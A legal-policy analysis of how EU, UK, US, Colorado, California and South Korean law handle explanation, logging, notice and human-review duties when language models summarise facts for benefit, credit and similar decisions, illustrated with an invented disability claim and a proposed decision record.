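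The logging rules do not expressly require a benefit agency to keep the model's draft or the caseworker's changes. An agency might have a log showing that the software produced a summary at 10:42, but no record that the summary left out the words "on a good day". Regulators could decide that such a log is not detailed enough, and a technical standard could specify more detail.

Six months may also be too short. If a tribunal hears the claimant's appeal after eight months, the agency may already have deleted the logs, unless other EU or national law sets a longer period. California's law on AI-written police reports is stricter about retention, requiring police to keep the model's first draft for as long as they keep the report.

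The provider must give regulators its documentation and logs if they make a reasoned request. National bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain documents through the regulator. The claimant cannot use these provisions to get the documents herself.

### Informing deployers and supporting reviewers

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to give deployers instructions for use. These must cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, the known circumstances that could make it less accurate and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups. The article does not entitle the affected person to any information, so *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* is wrong to treat it as a duty to provide explanations that let people contest decisions.

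Article 13 requires the provider to state which accuracy measures it used but does not specify which ones to use. Suppose a provider reports that 98% of the statements in its summaries match the transcript. "Can walk 50 metres" might count as a match, and the figure would not account for facts that the model left out. An agency that wants to know the omission rate may have to ask for it in the contract.

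Article 14 covers human oversight. The provider must supply a system that lets reviewers understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The system must also enable reviewers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Awareness alone may do little, as Gaudeul and colleagues found when they warned staff about a biased model.

Article 26 correspondingly requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. That support could include enough time to check a file, but neither article sets a minimum time or requires the deployer to measure how many errors its reviewers catch. A lenient regulator might therefore accept a caseworker having ten minutes to review a forty-minute interview.

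Since February 2025, providers and deployers have had a duty to address their staff's understanding of AI, including that of reviewers. The July 2026 amendment softened this duty. Organisations must now "take measures to support" that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. An agency could probably comply by running a suitable training course, even if its caseworkers still missed most omissions afterwards.

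### Telling people that AI was involved

Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to ensure that people who interact with an AI system, such as a chatbot, know that it is AI. This does not help a claimant who speaks only to a human caseworker, because the claimant never interacts with the model that summarises the interview. Providers must also mark AI-generated text in a form that software can detect, though those with systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The mark might help an auditor find AI-written passages, but the rule does not require the agency to show it to the claimant.

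A more useful duty under Article 26 starts in December 2027. Deployers must then tell people if an Annex III system makes, or helps make, decisions about them. Because the duty covers systems that only assist, the agency cannot avoid it merely by having a caseworker sign the decision. The notice need not include any of the model's output, but a claimant who knows that a model was involved can at least ask to see that output.

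South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires businesses to tell users in advance that they are using generative AI or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes loan screening and hiring. The Act distinguishes users from the people a system affects, so a notice given to an agency that uses a summarising tool might never reach a claimant.

California's privacy regulations require businesses to give notice before they use certain automated technology for significant decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education or healthcare. Businesses that already use it have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The regulations cover businesses above certain size or data thresholds but not government agencies, so a state benefit office would not have to give notice under them.

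### Assessing the risks before use

Article 27 of the AI Act requires certain deployers to assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before using it for the first time. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Deployers must identify who is likely to be affected, the specific risks to them, how humans will oversee the system and how people can complain. They must then report the results to the regulator.

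Since 2018, the GDPR has required a similar assessment when an organisation's use of personal data is likely to create a high risk to people. According to A&O Shearman, the July 2026 amendment aligns the two assessments so that AI governance and data protection teams can work together. This may save effort, but a benefit agency still needs to ask explicitly what a summary might omit. An assessment that considered only leaks and unauthorised access would miss the risk that an accurate-looking summary leads the agency to wrongly refuse a claim.

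Both duties concern a system or a type of processing, and an organisation carries them out before it knows which cases will go wrong. They can still help an individual claimant indirectly. For example, if the agency promised in its assessment that caseworkers would play every recording, a tribunal could ask why nobody played the claimant's.

### Explaining a decision under the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives an affected person the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most Annex III systems, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

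The agency in the invented case would have to explain that a language model summarised the interview, and probably also that the claimant's walking distance led to the refusal. If the agency quoted the finding that she "can walk 50 metres", she could see what was missing. But "main elements" is vague, and an agency might answer only that she "did not meet the mobility criteria". Article 86 does not expressly entitle her to the summary or to the passage it was based on.

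Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, is more specific. Brandes describes its Article 17, which requires a platform that removes someone's post to state the facts and circumstances it relied on, whether it used automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and how to seek redress. Under these two laws, a person whose post is removed has a clearer right to the facts than someone who loses a benefit. National administrative law may fill that gap, but it differs from country to country.

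It is also unclear whether Article 86 has any effect yet. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which covers monitoring and remedies (Prighter, *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*), so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*).

However, the Article 86 right applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among the postponed sections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore concludes that, in practice, Article 86 will take effect only as the high-risk rules do.

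A claimant probably cannot rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, partly because of the Act's rules on older systems. Under Article 111, the Act generally does not apply to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the high-risk duties start, unless the design changes significantly from that date. This covers every Annex III system in use today. A claimant could argue that Annex III already identifies the relevant systems without the postponed classification rules, but she would still have to overcome Article 111.

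According to the recitals, which explain the regulation's purpose, a provider may keep supplying further units of an older system as long as its design stays the same. A private bank could therefore use an unchanged credit tool indefinitely without these duties. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The amended article leaves open whether replacing a tool's underlying language model is a significant change in design. If regulators decide that it is, few tools built on language models will stay exempt for long, because providers replace their models often.

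### What a GDPR explanation must contain

The GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, which the organisation that controls their data must provide. The right covers decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply if a human took a real part in the decision.

In the leading case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and supplied a score that suggested very good credit, which could hardly explain the refusal.

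An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the data used about her, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The expert also thought the company should list the scores it had calculated under the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and must show which of the person's data the organisation used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, and organisations must explain a system even if it is complex.

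The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how much a change in their data would have changed the result. In a benefit system with fixed rules, for example, the agency could tell a claimant that she scored 4 points and would have scored 10 if her file had recorded that her walking was limited on most days. She would then know which fact to challenge.

Forwarding a language model's own explanation does not show which procedure was "actually" applied, because the explanation may not reflect how the model produced its output. If the model itself makes the decision, the organisation would have to test edited versions of the file to learn which facts affected the decision.

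### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that it could withhold further information as a trade secret. Austrian law supported that position because it generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret.

The Court rejected any such general exclusion. An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see.

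This procedure protects people better than a blanket refusal, but it takes effort to use and can be slow. CK won a final order against the company in October 2019. The Court of Justice ruled more than five years later, and the case then had to go back to the court in Vienna. A benefit claimant with rent to pay may not be able to wait that long for an explanation.

### Seeing and correcting the facts

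The GDPR's more general right of access is better suited to model-generated facts. Anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not a person made the decision. In the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, the Court held that CK could use this right to check the accuracy of her data and to obtain the credit profile the company had generated about her.

By the same reasoning, a summary of a claimant's interview is personal data, even though a model wrote it. The claimant could ask for the summary and compare it with what she said. If the agency still had the model's original draft, her request should normally cover that too. But the GDPR does not specifically require organisations to save each draft, and its rule against keeping personal data longer than necessary gives some organisations a reason to delete drafts.

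She could then ask for a correction under Article 16, which matters for omissions because it covers incomplete as well as inaccurate data. The agency might argue that "can walk 50 metres" is accurate because she said those words, but it would find it harder to argue that the sentence is complete without "on a good day".

These rights have limits. An organisation normally has a month to answer and can extend that by two months for a complex request. EU and national law can restrict access for certain purposes, where this is necessary and proportionate. Correcting the file does not oblige the agency to reconsider the refusal, so the claimant may still have to appeal. She also has little reason to ask for a summary if nobody has told her it exists.

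Access requests could become harder to use. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the GDPR, in a separate bill from the one that delayed the AI Act. One amendment would let organisations refuse requests made for purposes other than data protection. If regulators read that broadly, an agency might refuse a claimant's request for her summary because she wanted it for an appeal. Another amendment would rewrite the article on automated decisions as a list of the conditions under which organisations may make them. Regulation 2026/1744 did not amend the GDPR, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* still described the existing rights in October 2026.

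### Explanations in the UK, the United States and South Korea

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows more solely automated decisions than EU law does, but requires safeguards for significant ones. Since February 2026, an organisation has had to give the person information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards cover only the decision, so a person who wants to see or correct a sentence in a summary would use the UK's rights of access and correction, which resemble the EU's.

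American credit law has required lenders to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B, a lender that refuses an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered, a standard close to the European Court's test. The duty applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

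In 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued guidance that lenders could not use a complex algorithm as an excuse for giving vague or inaccurate reasons. The bureau has since withdrawn many of its guidance documents. That matters less here because the duty comes from the Act and the regulation, which lenders must follow with or without the guidance.

A lender can accurately state why it refused a loan even if the decision relied on a factual error. For example, a model summarising an applicant's payslips might record a monthly income of $2,400 instead of $4,200. If the lender refused the loan because of that figure, "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would be an accurate reason. But the applicant would not learn from it what income was recorded, and might assume that the lender had strict standards.

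California's privacy regulations will let consumers ask how a business used automated technology in a significant decision about them. The business must explain the purpose, the logic and the outcome for that person. This requires more than a list of reasons, but the business does not have to trace each statement to its source.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it in 2025, and replaced it in May 2026, before it had taken effect, with a narrower law that applies from 1 January 2027. After an unfavourable decision, a deployer will have to explain the technology's role in plain language and give the person a way to correct inaccurate personal data and ask for human review. The Colorado law connects the explanation to correcting facts more directly than Article 86 does.

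State laws of this kind face federal opposition. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In the order, he criticised Colorado's original law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so organisations still have to comply unless Congress overrides the law or a court blocks it.

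In South Korea, businesses that provide high-impact AI must prepare to explain its results and the main criteria behind them, as far as technically feasible. They must also arrange human supervision and keep records of their safety measures. The feasibility condition could weaken the duty to explain for language models, whose results are among the hardest to explain. The European Court, by contrast, did not accept complexity as an excuse for failing to give an explanation.

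### Who enforces these duties

National regulators will enforce most of the AI Act's high-risk duties. One exception is that the Commission's AI Office will oversee providers whose systems are built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group. A benefit agency that buys such a system remains under its national regulator. Companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking most provider and deployer duties. The higher amount applies, except for smaller companies, which face the lower one. Article 86 is not on the Act's main list of duties that carry these fines, so penalties for refusing an explanation will depend largely on national law. Each member state also decides whether its regulators may fine public authorities.

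GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of turnover, and people can also claim compensation in court. American loan applicants can sue lenders under the credit law. In Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the new AI law. South Korea's fines are small, at most 30 million won, and its government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

### Duties by law

The dates for high-risk duties in this table are for Annex III uses. For regulated products, the same duties start on 2 August 2028.

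| Law and duty | Who owes it to whom | From | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: technical documentation | Provider to regulators | 2 December 2027 | The system as a whole |
| AI Act: logs | Provider and deployer to regulators | 2 December 2027 | A model-generated fact, if the log contains the text |
| AI Act: instructions for use | Provider to deployer | 2 December 2027 | The system as a whole |
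| AI Act: human oversight | Provider and deployer, under regulators' supervision | 2 December 2027 | Model-generated facts, which the reviewer must be able to reject |
| AI Act: notice | Deployer to affected person | 2 December 2027 | The use of AI in the decision |
| AI Act: impact assessment | Certain deployers to regulators | 2 December 2027 | The system as a whole |
| AI Act: explanation (Article 86) | Deployer to affected person | Formally 2 August 2026, but probably no effect until 2 December 2027 | The final decision, and facts only if they are "main elements" |
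| GDPR: access and correction | Organisation to affected person | 25 May 2018 | Model-generated facts |
| GDPR: logic of automated decisions | Organisation to affected person | 25 May 2018 | The final decision and the data used for it |
| UK: safeguards for automated decisions | Organisation to affected person | February 2026 | The final decision |
| US credit law: specific reasons | Lender to applicant | Already in force | The final decision |
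| California: access to information about automated decisions | Business to consumer | 1 January 2027 | The final decision and how the technology contributed |
| Colorado: explanation and human review | Deployer to affected person | 1 January 2027 | The final decision |
| Colorado: correction of personal data | Deployer to affected person | 1 January 2027 | Facts used in the decision, which could include model-generated ones |
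| South Korea: explanation of results | Business that provides high-impact AI to users and affected people | 22 January 2026 | The system's result and main criteria |

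## When does a human reviewer take a decision outside those laws?

Many duties on automated decisions apply only if no person took a real part in the decision. By adding a reviewer, an organisation may therefore give the affected person one protection and remove others, such as notice, an explanation or a right to have a human reconsider. That may be a fair exchange if the reviewer examines the evidence, but if the review is nominal, the person loses those rights without gaining any real protection.

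Some rights apply whether a person or a machine made the decision, such as the right to access personal data under the GDPR and the right to reasons for a refusal under American credit law.

### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Regulators do not read "solely" literally, so a bank cannot avoid the article just by having an employee click "confirm". In 2019, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, summarised the existing guidance, which requires that reviewers weigh up a system's recommendation, do not apply it "routinely", and have the authority and competence to go against it.

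The leading judgment concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor credit score. OQ asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it merely supplied scores while the bank made the decisions.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The outcome therefore depended on a finding of fact, as noted in an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023). It might be different for a lender whose staff often overruled low scores.

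The Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone had been treated as making the decision, OQ would have had to ask it to explain a formula that only SCHUFA knew. In *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the lawyer Ruth Boardman notes that the duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers a language model's summary. A score predicts something about a person, while a summary entry such as "monthly income: 2,400" is only meant to report what a payslip shows. But if a lender refuses everyone below a fixed income and nobody checks the figure, the summary determines the outcome as much as SCHUFA's score did. An applicant could then argue that the whole process, from summary to refusal, was solely automated.

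### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

Since February 2026, UK law has treated a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), lists what the person involved should do or have:

- review the decision at a point when this can affect the result
- be able to influence the outcome
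- have the discretion and authority to change it
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The list is not exhaustive, and it applies to every decision. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The organisation must complete the review before applying the decision and should keep a record of the review. According to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026), the guidance was still a draft in August. The ICO must also write a statutory code, which courts will have to take into account.

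Under the draft, a person who only enters data for a system that then decides does not count as involved. If a caseworker corrects the facts and a program applies the rules, the decision might therefore still be solely automated when nobody can change the program's result, however carefully the caseworker checks the recording. But the draft does not treat software as making its own decision if it merely applies a simple rule that a human set. A decision about a points-based benefit could therefore be classified either way. An agency that wanted to be safe would apply the legal safeguards as well as the factual review.

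In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO reports that most employers it engaged with thought their recruitment software only supported decisions, although the evidence suggested that it was making some of them. In one case study, the software marked job applicants red, amber or green. The hiring manager was trained to review every score, but read the green applications and rejected the red ones after a glance. The ICO considers those rejections solely automated.

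The same hiring round can therefore contain both kinds of decision, and the applicants the software rates lowest get the least human attention. The report also cites a survey in which 37% of 1,000 recruitment and personnel professionals said they automated rejections entirely. Employers may automate rejections if they provide the safeguards that the law requires for automated decisions. Otherwise, a person must review the rejections.

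### California's three requirements

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the technology's output to decide without human involvement. According to the National Law Review, a person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

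The reviewer must meet all three requirements. A trained loan officer who could overrule the software but considers only its output would fail the requirement to analyse other relevant information. The regulations do not set a minimum review time, so a business could meet the requirements in two minutes on a simple file but need more than twenty on a complicated one.

The definition is close to what business groups had asked for. In comments on an earlier draft, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the right to opt out of automated decisions should apply only where no human was involved, and that the draft would unreasonably burden businesses (CalChamber, 2025).

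### Colorado's test of influence

Under Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a person's approval does not by itself exempt a decision. The act applies when technology "materially influences" an important decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking people or recommending a result. A bank that relies on a credit score is covered even if an employee considers every score carefully.

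The act excludes tools that people use only to summarise, organise or draft information for human review in administrative processing. It also excludes summaries prepared for human review if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision.

The act also defines "meaningful human review" as review by someone who considers the available primary evidence, has training and authority, and does not default to the system's output. But this definition applies to the review that people can request after an unfavourable decision, and only as far as is "commercially reasonable". The exclusions for summaries refer only to "human review". A lender could therefore argue that its summarising tool is excluded even if its staff never compare the summaries with the payslips. An applicant could reply that a wrong income figure that leads to a refusal has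 influenced the outcome.

### Is summarising a file a preparatory task?

The EU's AI Act starts from a system's purpose rather than from who signs the decision. In the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement alone does not stop a system from being high-risk. But Article 6(3) exempts systems on the Annex III list that pose no significant risk, including because they do not materially influence decisions. A provider can claim the exemption if the system does one of four things:

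- performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into folders
- improves work that a person has already completed
- detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- performs a preparatory task for an assessment

The provider assesses its own system, documents its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Regulators can overrule the assessment and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

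The draft guidelines suggest that summarising a file will usually qualify for the exemption. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official who decides on healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. It would also exempt a tool that transcribes and summarises a conversation with a benefit applicant, if the official takes part in the conversation and can check the summary. Neutral summaries of asylum interviews, like those the Home Office's tool is meant to produce, would also count as preparatory, but they would lose the exemption if they added new material, assessed credibility or linked the applicant's statements to the law.

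The invented disability claim closely resembles the conversation example, at least if the caseworker who approved the summary also conducted the interview. If the tool is exempt, Article 26 will not require the agency to tell the claimant about it when the high-risk duties begin, and she will have no right to an explanation under Article 86. She could still request the summary under the GDPR if she knew it existed.

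These examples are hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Under the draft, a preparatory task should have a very low possible impact on the assessment that follows, yet a summary that omits the words "on a good day" can decide a claim. The draft also denies the exemption for narrow procedural tasks to software that labels material "useful" or "less useful". Summarizing is similar, because it leaves out whatever the model treated as less important.

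The Commission's reasoning makes sense only if officials read the reports. Yet the provider claims the exemption before anyone uses the system, by describing how it expects people to use it. A provider could write in its instructions that officials must read every report, and an agency could then give them no time to do so. The agency might then take on the provider's duties. Under the Commission's general principles, this happens when an organisation changes a system's intended purpose, which includes the conditions of use, so that the system becomes high-risk. A regulator could treat decisions made from summaries alone as such a change, but the agency could answer that it had used the tool badly without changing its purpose.

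The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their health, reliability or economic situation. Copying an income from a payslip is not profiling, but describing the applicant as "financially unreliable" almost certainly is. A provider that wants the exemption therefore has to keep such judgements out of the summaries, which is difficult to guarantee with a language model.

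A summarising tool can also lose the exemption if it is linked to other AI systems. The Commission would assess linked systems as a whole if their combined output materially influences a decision. A bank could not exempt a model that summarises files just by describing it as separate from the model that scores them.

The guidelines are not binding, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026. *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026), in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. If that version keeps these examples, preparing a summary can take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk rules, even though preparing a score can itself be an automated decision under the GDPR.

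### Medical messages in California

Under California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, a hospital, clinic or doctor's office that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical information must disclose this in the message and explain how to reach a human. The notice is not required if a licensed or certified healthcare provider has read and reviewed the message.

This exception is reasonable because a doctor who has checked a message can take responsibility for it, and patients may stop noticing a warning that appears on everything. But the law does not define how thorough the review must be or require a separate record of it. Suppose a model drafts "your results are normal" and overlooks one abnormal value. If a doctor skims the draft and sends it, the patient sees an ordinary message from the doctor. Without the review, the patient would have known that AI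 wrote the message and might have asked someone to check it.

### Cigna and 1.2 seconds per claim

The best-known allegation of nominal review concerns PxDx, a system used by the American health insurer Cigna that is not a language model. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that the software compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. It passed mismatches to company doctors, who could reject them in batches without opening the patients' files. According to the report, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

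Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple tool for matching codes, not artificial intelligence, and that it sped up payment for common, inexpensive procedures. It also said the checks came after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. That may be true, but a patient whose claim is denied can still receive the bill. The complaint that doctors approved denials without considering the patient's condition also applies even if the software is simple.

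Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a judge decides only whether the allegations could support a case, not whether they are true.

ProPublica relied on internal documents and former employees. A patient who received a denial that a doctor approved could not have learned how long the doctor spent on it.

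### One refusal under each test

In the earlier example, a language model recorded a loan applicant's monthly income as 2,400, although the payslips show 4,200. Suppose the lender's software compares the facts the model recorded with the lender's limits and proposes a refusal, and an employee approves the refusal after 20 seconds. The table applies each jurisdiction's test to this decision as if the lender operated there.

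| Test | Does it cover the refusal? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Probably, if the employee merely confirmed the proposal | Evidence that the employee weighed the proposal and could reject it |
| UK: meaningful human involvement | Probably, because 20 seconds leaves little time to consider the relevant data | A record of what the employee examined, and proof of training and authority |
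| California privacy regulations | Probably, if they apply to the lender's data, much of which is exempt under federal financial privacy law | Evidence that the employee understood the output, analysed other relevant information and could change the result |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably, because the recorded income led to the proposed refusal | Evidence that the tool only summarised information and did not materially influence the outcome |
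| AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably high-risk, because the model's facts feed directly into the proposed refusal | The system's intended purpose and design, much more than the length of this review |
| California, AB 3030 | No, because it covers only medical messages | For a medical message, whether a licensed provider read and reviewed it |

Approval in 20 seconds is suspicious but does not prove that the employee had no real involvement. If the screen showed the payslip next to the recorded income, the employee could have compared them in that time. The employee might also have read the payslips before opening the approval screen. But if the file contained six documents and the log shows that nobody opened any of them, the lender would struggle to argue that the employee was really involved under the GDPR, UK law or California's regulations.

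How often employees agree with the software is also limited evidence of whether they review its proposals. Suppose it proposes 1,000 refusals and 30 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reverse those 30 and approve 97%, while a reviewer who never looked would approve 100%, so a regulator who saw only the approval rates might barely notice the difference. The regulator would learn more by checking whether reviewers reversed the wrong proposals, which requires comparing a sample of files with their source records.

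### The case for these thresholds

Without a threshold, the laws would impose heavy duties on tools that hardly affect anyone. Colorado's act excludes calculators, spell-checkers and databases, and few people would want a bank to send a notice each time an employee used one. The European Commission also wants to avoid burdening most systems used in areas such as employment and public services.

Genuine review can also make some duties unnecessary. For example, the right to ask for a human decision adds little if a competent person has already examined a loan applicant's payslips and decided. A threshold based on real involvement gives organisations a reason to provide it, since a lender that trains its staff and gives them enough time to review each case avoids the extra duties. Under the ICO's approach, an employer with 10,000 applications for one job can instead automate the first round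 openly, with the legal safeguards, which may be more honest than pretending that a manager read them all.

### The case against them

The same threshold gives organisations a reason to add nominal human review. If a lender refuses 100,000 applications a year, reviewing each one for 20 seconds takes about 560 hours, while reviewing each one for ten minutes takes nearly 16,700. Only the longer review might meet the legal test, but both leave an employee's name on the file, so a lender that expects nobody to check has a strong financial reason to choose the shorter one.

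Lawyers already present human involvement as a way to avoid the rules. An article in the National Law Review explains that businesses in California can escape "burdensome compliance activities" if people are sufficiently involved in their decisions, though the reviewers will probably have to be fairly senior. This is sound legal advice, but it shows that a business may think of human review as a way to reduce its legal duties before thinking of it as a way to find errors.

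The affected person will struggle to challenge a false claim of human involvement. If the lender decides that its employee's approval takes the refusal outside the law, it sends no notice about the model. An applicant who doesn't know that a model wrote the facts has no reason to ask whether anyone checked them. The ICO had to examine how employers worked to discover that they had misjudged their own hiring. An *ADM impact assessment* (2026) accompanying its draft guidance also refers to evidence of inconsistent practice.

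Even genuine review is a poor reason to withdraw notice. An applicant knows what she earns, so if she could see the recorded income, she could correct a mistake that a careful employee had missed. Colorado's test handles this better than California's because a lender must still inform her if software influenced the refusal, even when an employee reviewed it properly. But Colorado's exclusions for summaries could remove that protection when a language model wrote the incorrect fact.

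## What would a transparency mechanism have to provide?

The legal duties leave gaps when a language model only writes up the facts. An agency may be able to discard the draft, tell the claimant nothing about the summary and count a quick approval as review. A mechanism that closes these gaps has to meet the different needs of the reviewer, the affected person, the forum and the public. *Transparency in Generative AI Systems* (Smith and Luka, 2026) describes a survey of 400 end users, developers and policymakers. Only 32% of the end users had ever opened a model card, the provider's description of a model. A model card would be little use to the benefit claimant anyway, because she needs to see what the agency's file contains about her walking.

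### What the reviewer needs

The caseworker needs a link from each fact to the supporting passage in the source record, with enough of the recording on either side to include a qualifier such as "on a good day". An ordinary program should check that the quoted words appear at that point in the transcript, because a model can invent a quotation. The caseworker still has to judge whether the words support the fact.

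*Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models cannot currently trace their output to their training data. The agency doesn't need such tracing here, because its evidence about the claimant is in the interview, and linking a fact to an interview is much easier.

The system should also hold back the decision until someone has dealt with any gaps in the checklist of required facts. The screen could shade the parts of the transcript that the summary cites, so that the caseworker can skim the rest for important facts that aren't on the list, such as a remark about medication. Most of a forty-minute interview may be unshaded, so this would help only a caseworker who has time to read it.

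Finally, the caseworker must be able to edit a fact, and the edit must change the field that the rule uses. The screen could update the claimant's points after each edit. But a caseworker who wants a particular result could then see which fact to alter, so the agency might hide the total until the caseworker has approved the facts.

### What the affected person needs

The claimant needs notice that a model was involved, the facts the agency relies on, its reasons, and a way to correct mistakes. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has a standard for AI financial products that requires companies to give people specific information at the moment of a consequential recommendation or action. A general disclaimer is not enough, and companies must give more detail when the stakes are higher or the action is harder to reverse. By that standard, "we may use AI to process your claim"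 would fail. The benefit agency could instead write to the claimant before it decides:

> We used an AI system to summarise your interview on 2 March. The summary records that you can walk 50 metres. If you can do this on most days, we will refuse your claim. Please tell us by 16 March if this is wrong or if we have left anything out.

She can answer this letter without knowing anything about language models. The reasons in the final decision, such as the points awarded for each fact, should come from the procedure that produced the decision. If a model recommended the result, the agency should give only reasons that it has tested by changing the facts and running the model again.

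A correction procedure could work as follows:

1. The agency sends the claimant the facts and the passages that support them before it decides, at least when it expects to refuse.
2. She disputes a fact or adds a missing one, online, by phone or on paper.
3. A caseworker who did not approve the original summary compares her answer with the recording, accepts or rejects the change, and records why.
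4. The system applies the rule again to the corrected facts.
5. If the agency still refuses, she can appeal, and the tribunal receives the decision record with the disputed facts marked.

Some claimants will not open the letter, and others will not see why a few missing words matter, so the agency should not treat silence as agreement. In an emergency, such as a request for temporary housing, the agency may have to decide first and let the person correct the facts afterwards.

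### A complete decision record

A tribunal or regulator has to reconstruct what happened without relying on anyone's memory. The invented record below shows how the disability claim might go in a system with these links, checks and letters.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Source record | Recording and transcript of the interview on 2 March (41 minutes) |
| Source passage | 17:42 to 17:51: "I can walk 50 metres on a good day" |
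| Model version | The provider's exact version identifier, the settings and the installation date |
| Instructions | Full text of prompt version 12, which the head of claims approved on 14 January |
| Draft | 2 March, 15:10: "Claimant can walk 50 metres." |
| Omission check | "How often: not stated" |
| First edit | 3 March, 10:06, caseworker 114: added "on a good day" |
| Second edit | 4 March, 11:20, caseworker 114: added "two days a week", with a link to a recorded phone call |
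| Review time | Team manager allowed 20 minutes; caseworker used 16 and played the recording from 17:30 to 18:20 |
| Claimant's answer | Agency sent the facts on 4 March; claimant confirmed them on 9 March |
| Rule | Points table in force since 1 January; a claim needs 8 points |
| Facts used | Needs help with washing: yes (4 points). Walking limited on most days: yes (6 points) |
| Outcome | 10 March: award with 10 points, approved by caseworker 114 |

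If the agency had refused the claim, the tribunal could use the entry on instructions to identify the manager who accepted a prompt that loses qualifiers. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping such management decisions in the same log as technical events. Its basic format covers the time, system, person, type of event, model, dataset and deployment. It has no dedicated field for a source passage or an affected person's correction, but an agency could add both.

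Chaturvedi and colleagues found no standard format for recording how a system produced an individual output, but one may be coming. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an international standard on AI logging had reached its final draft by September 2026 and that a European one was awaiting approval.

### What the public needs

Journalists, researchers and legislators need to know how the system performs across all cases. A public register entry should state what the system writes, which decisions depend on it, who supplies it, which model it uses, who reviews its output and when it last changed.

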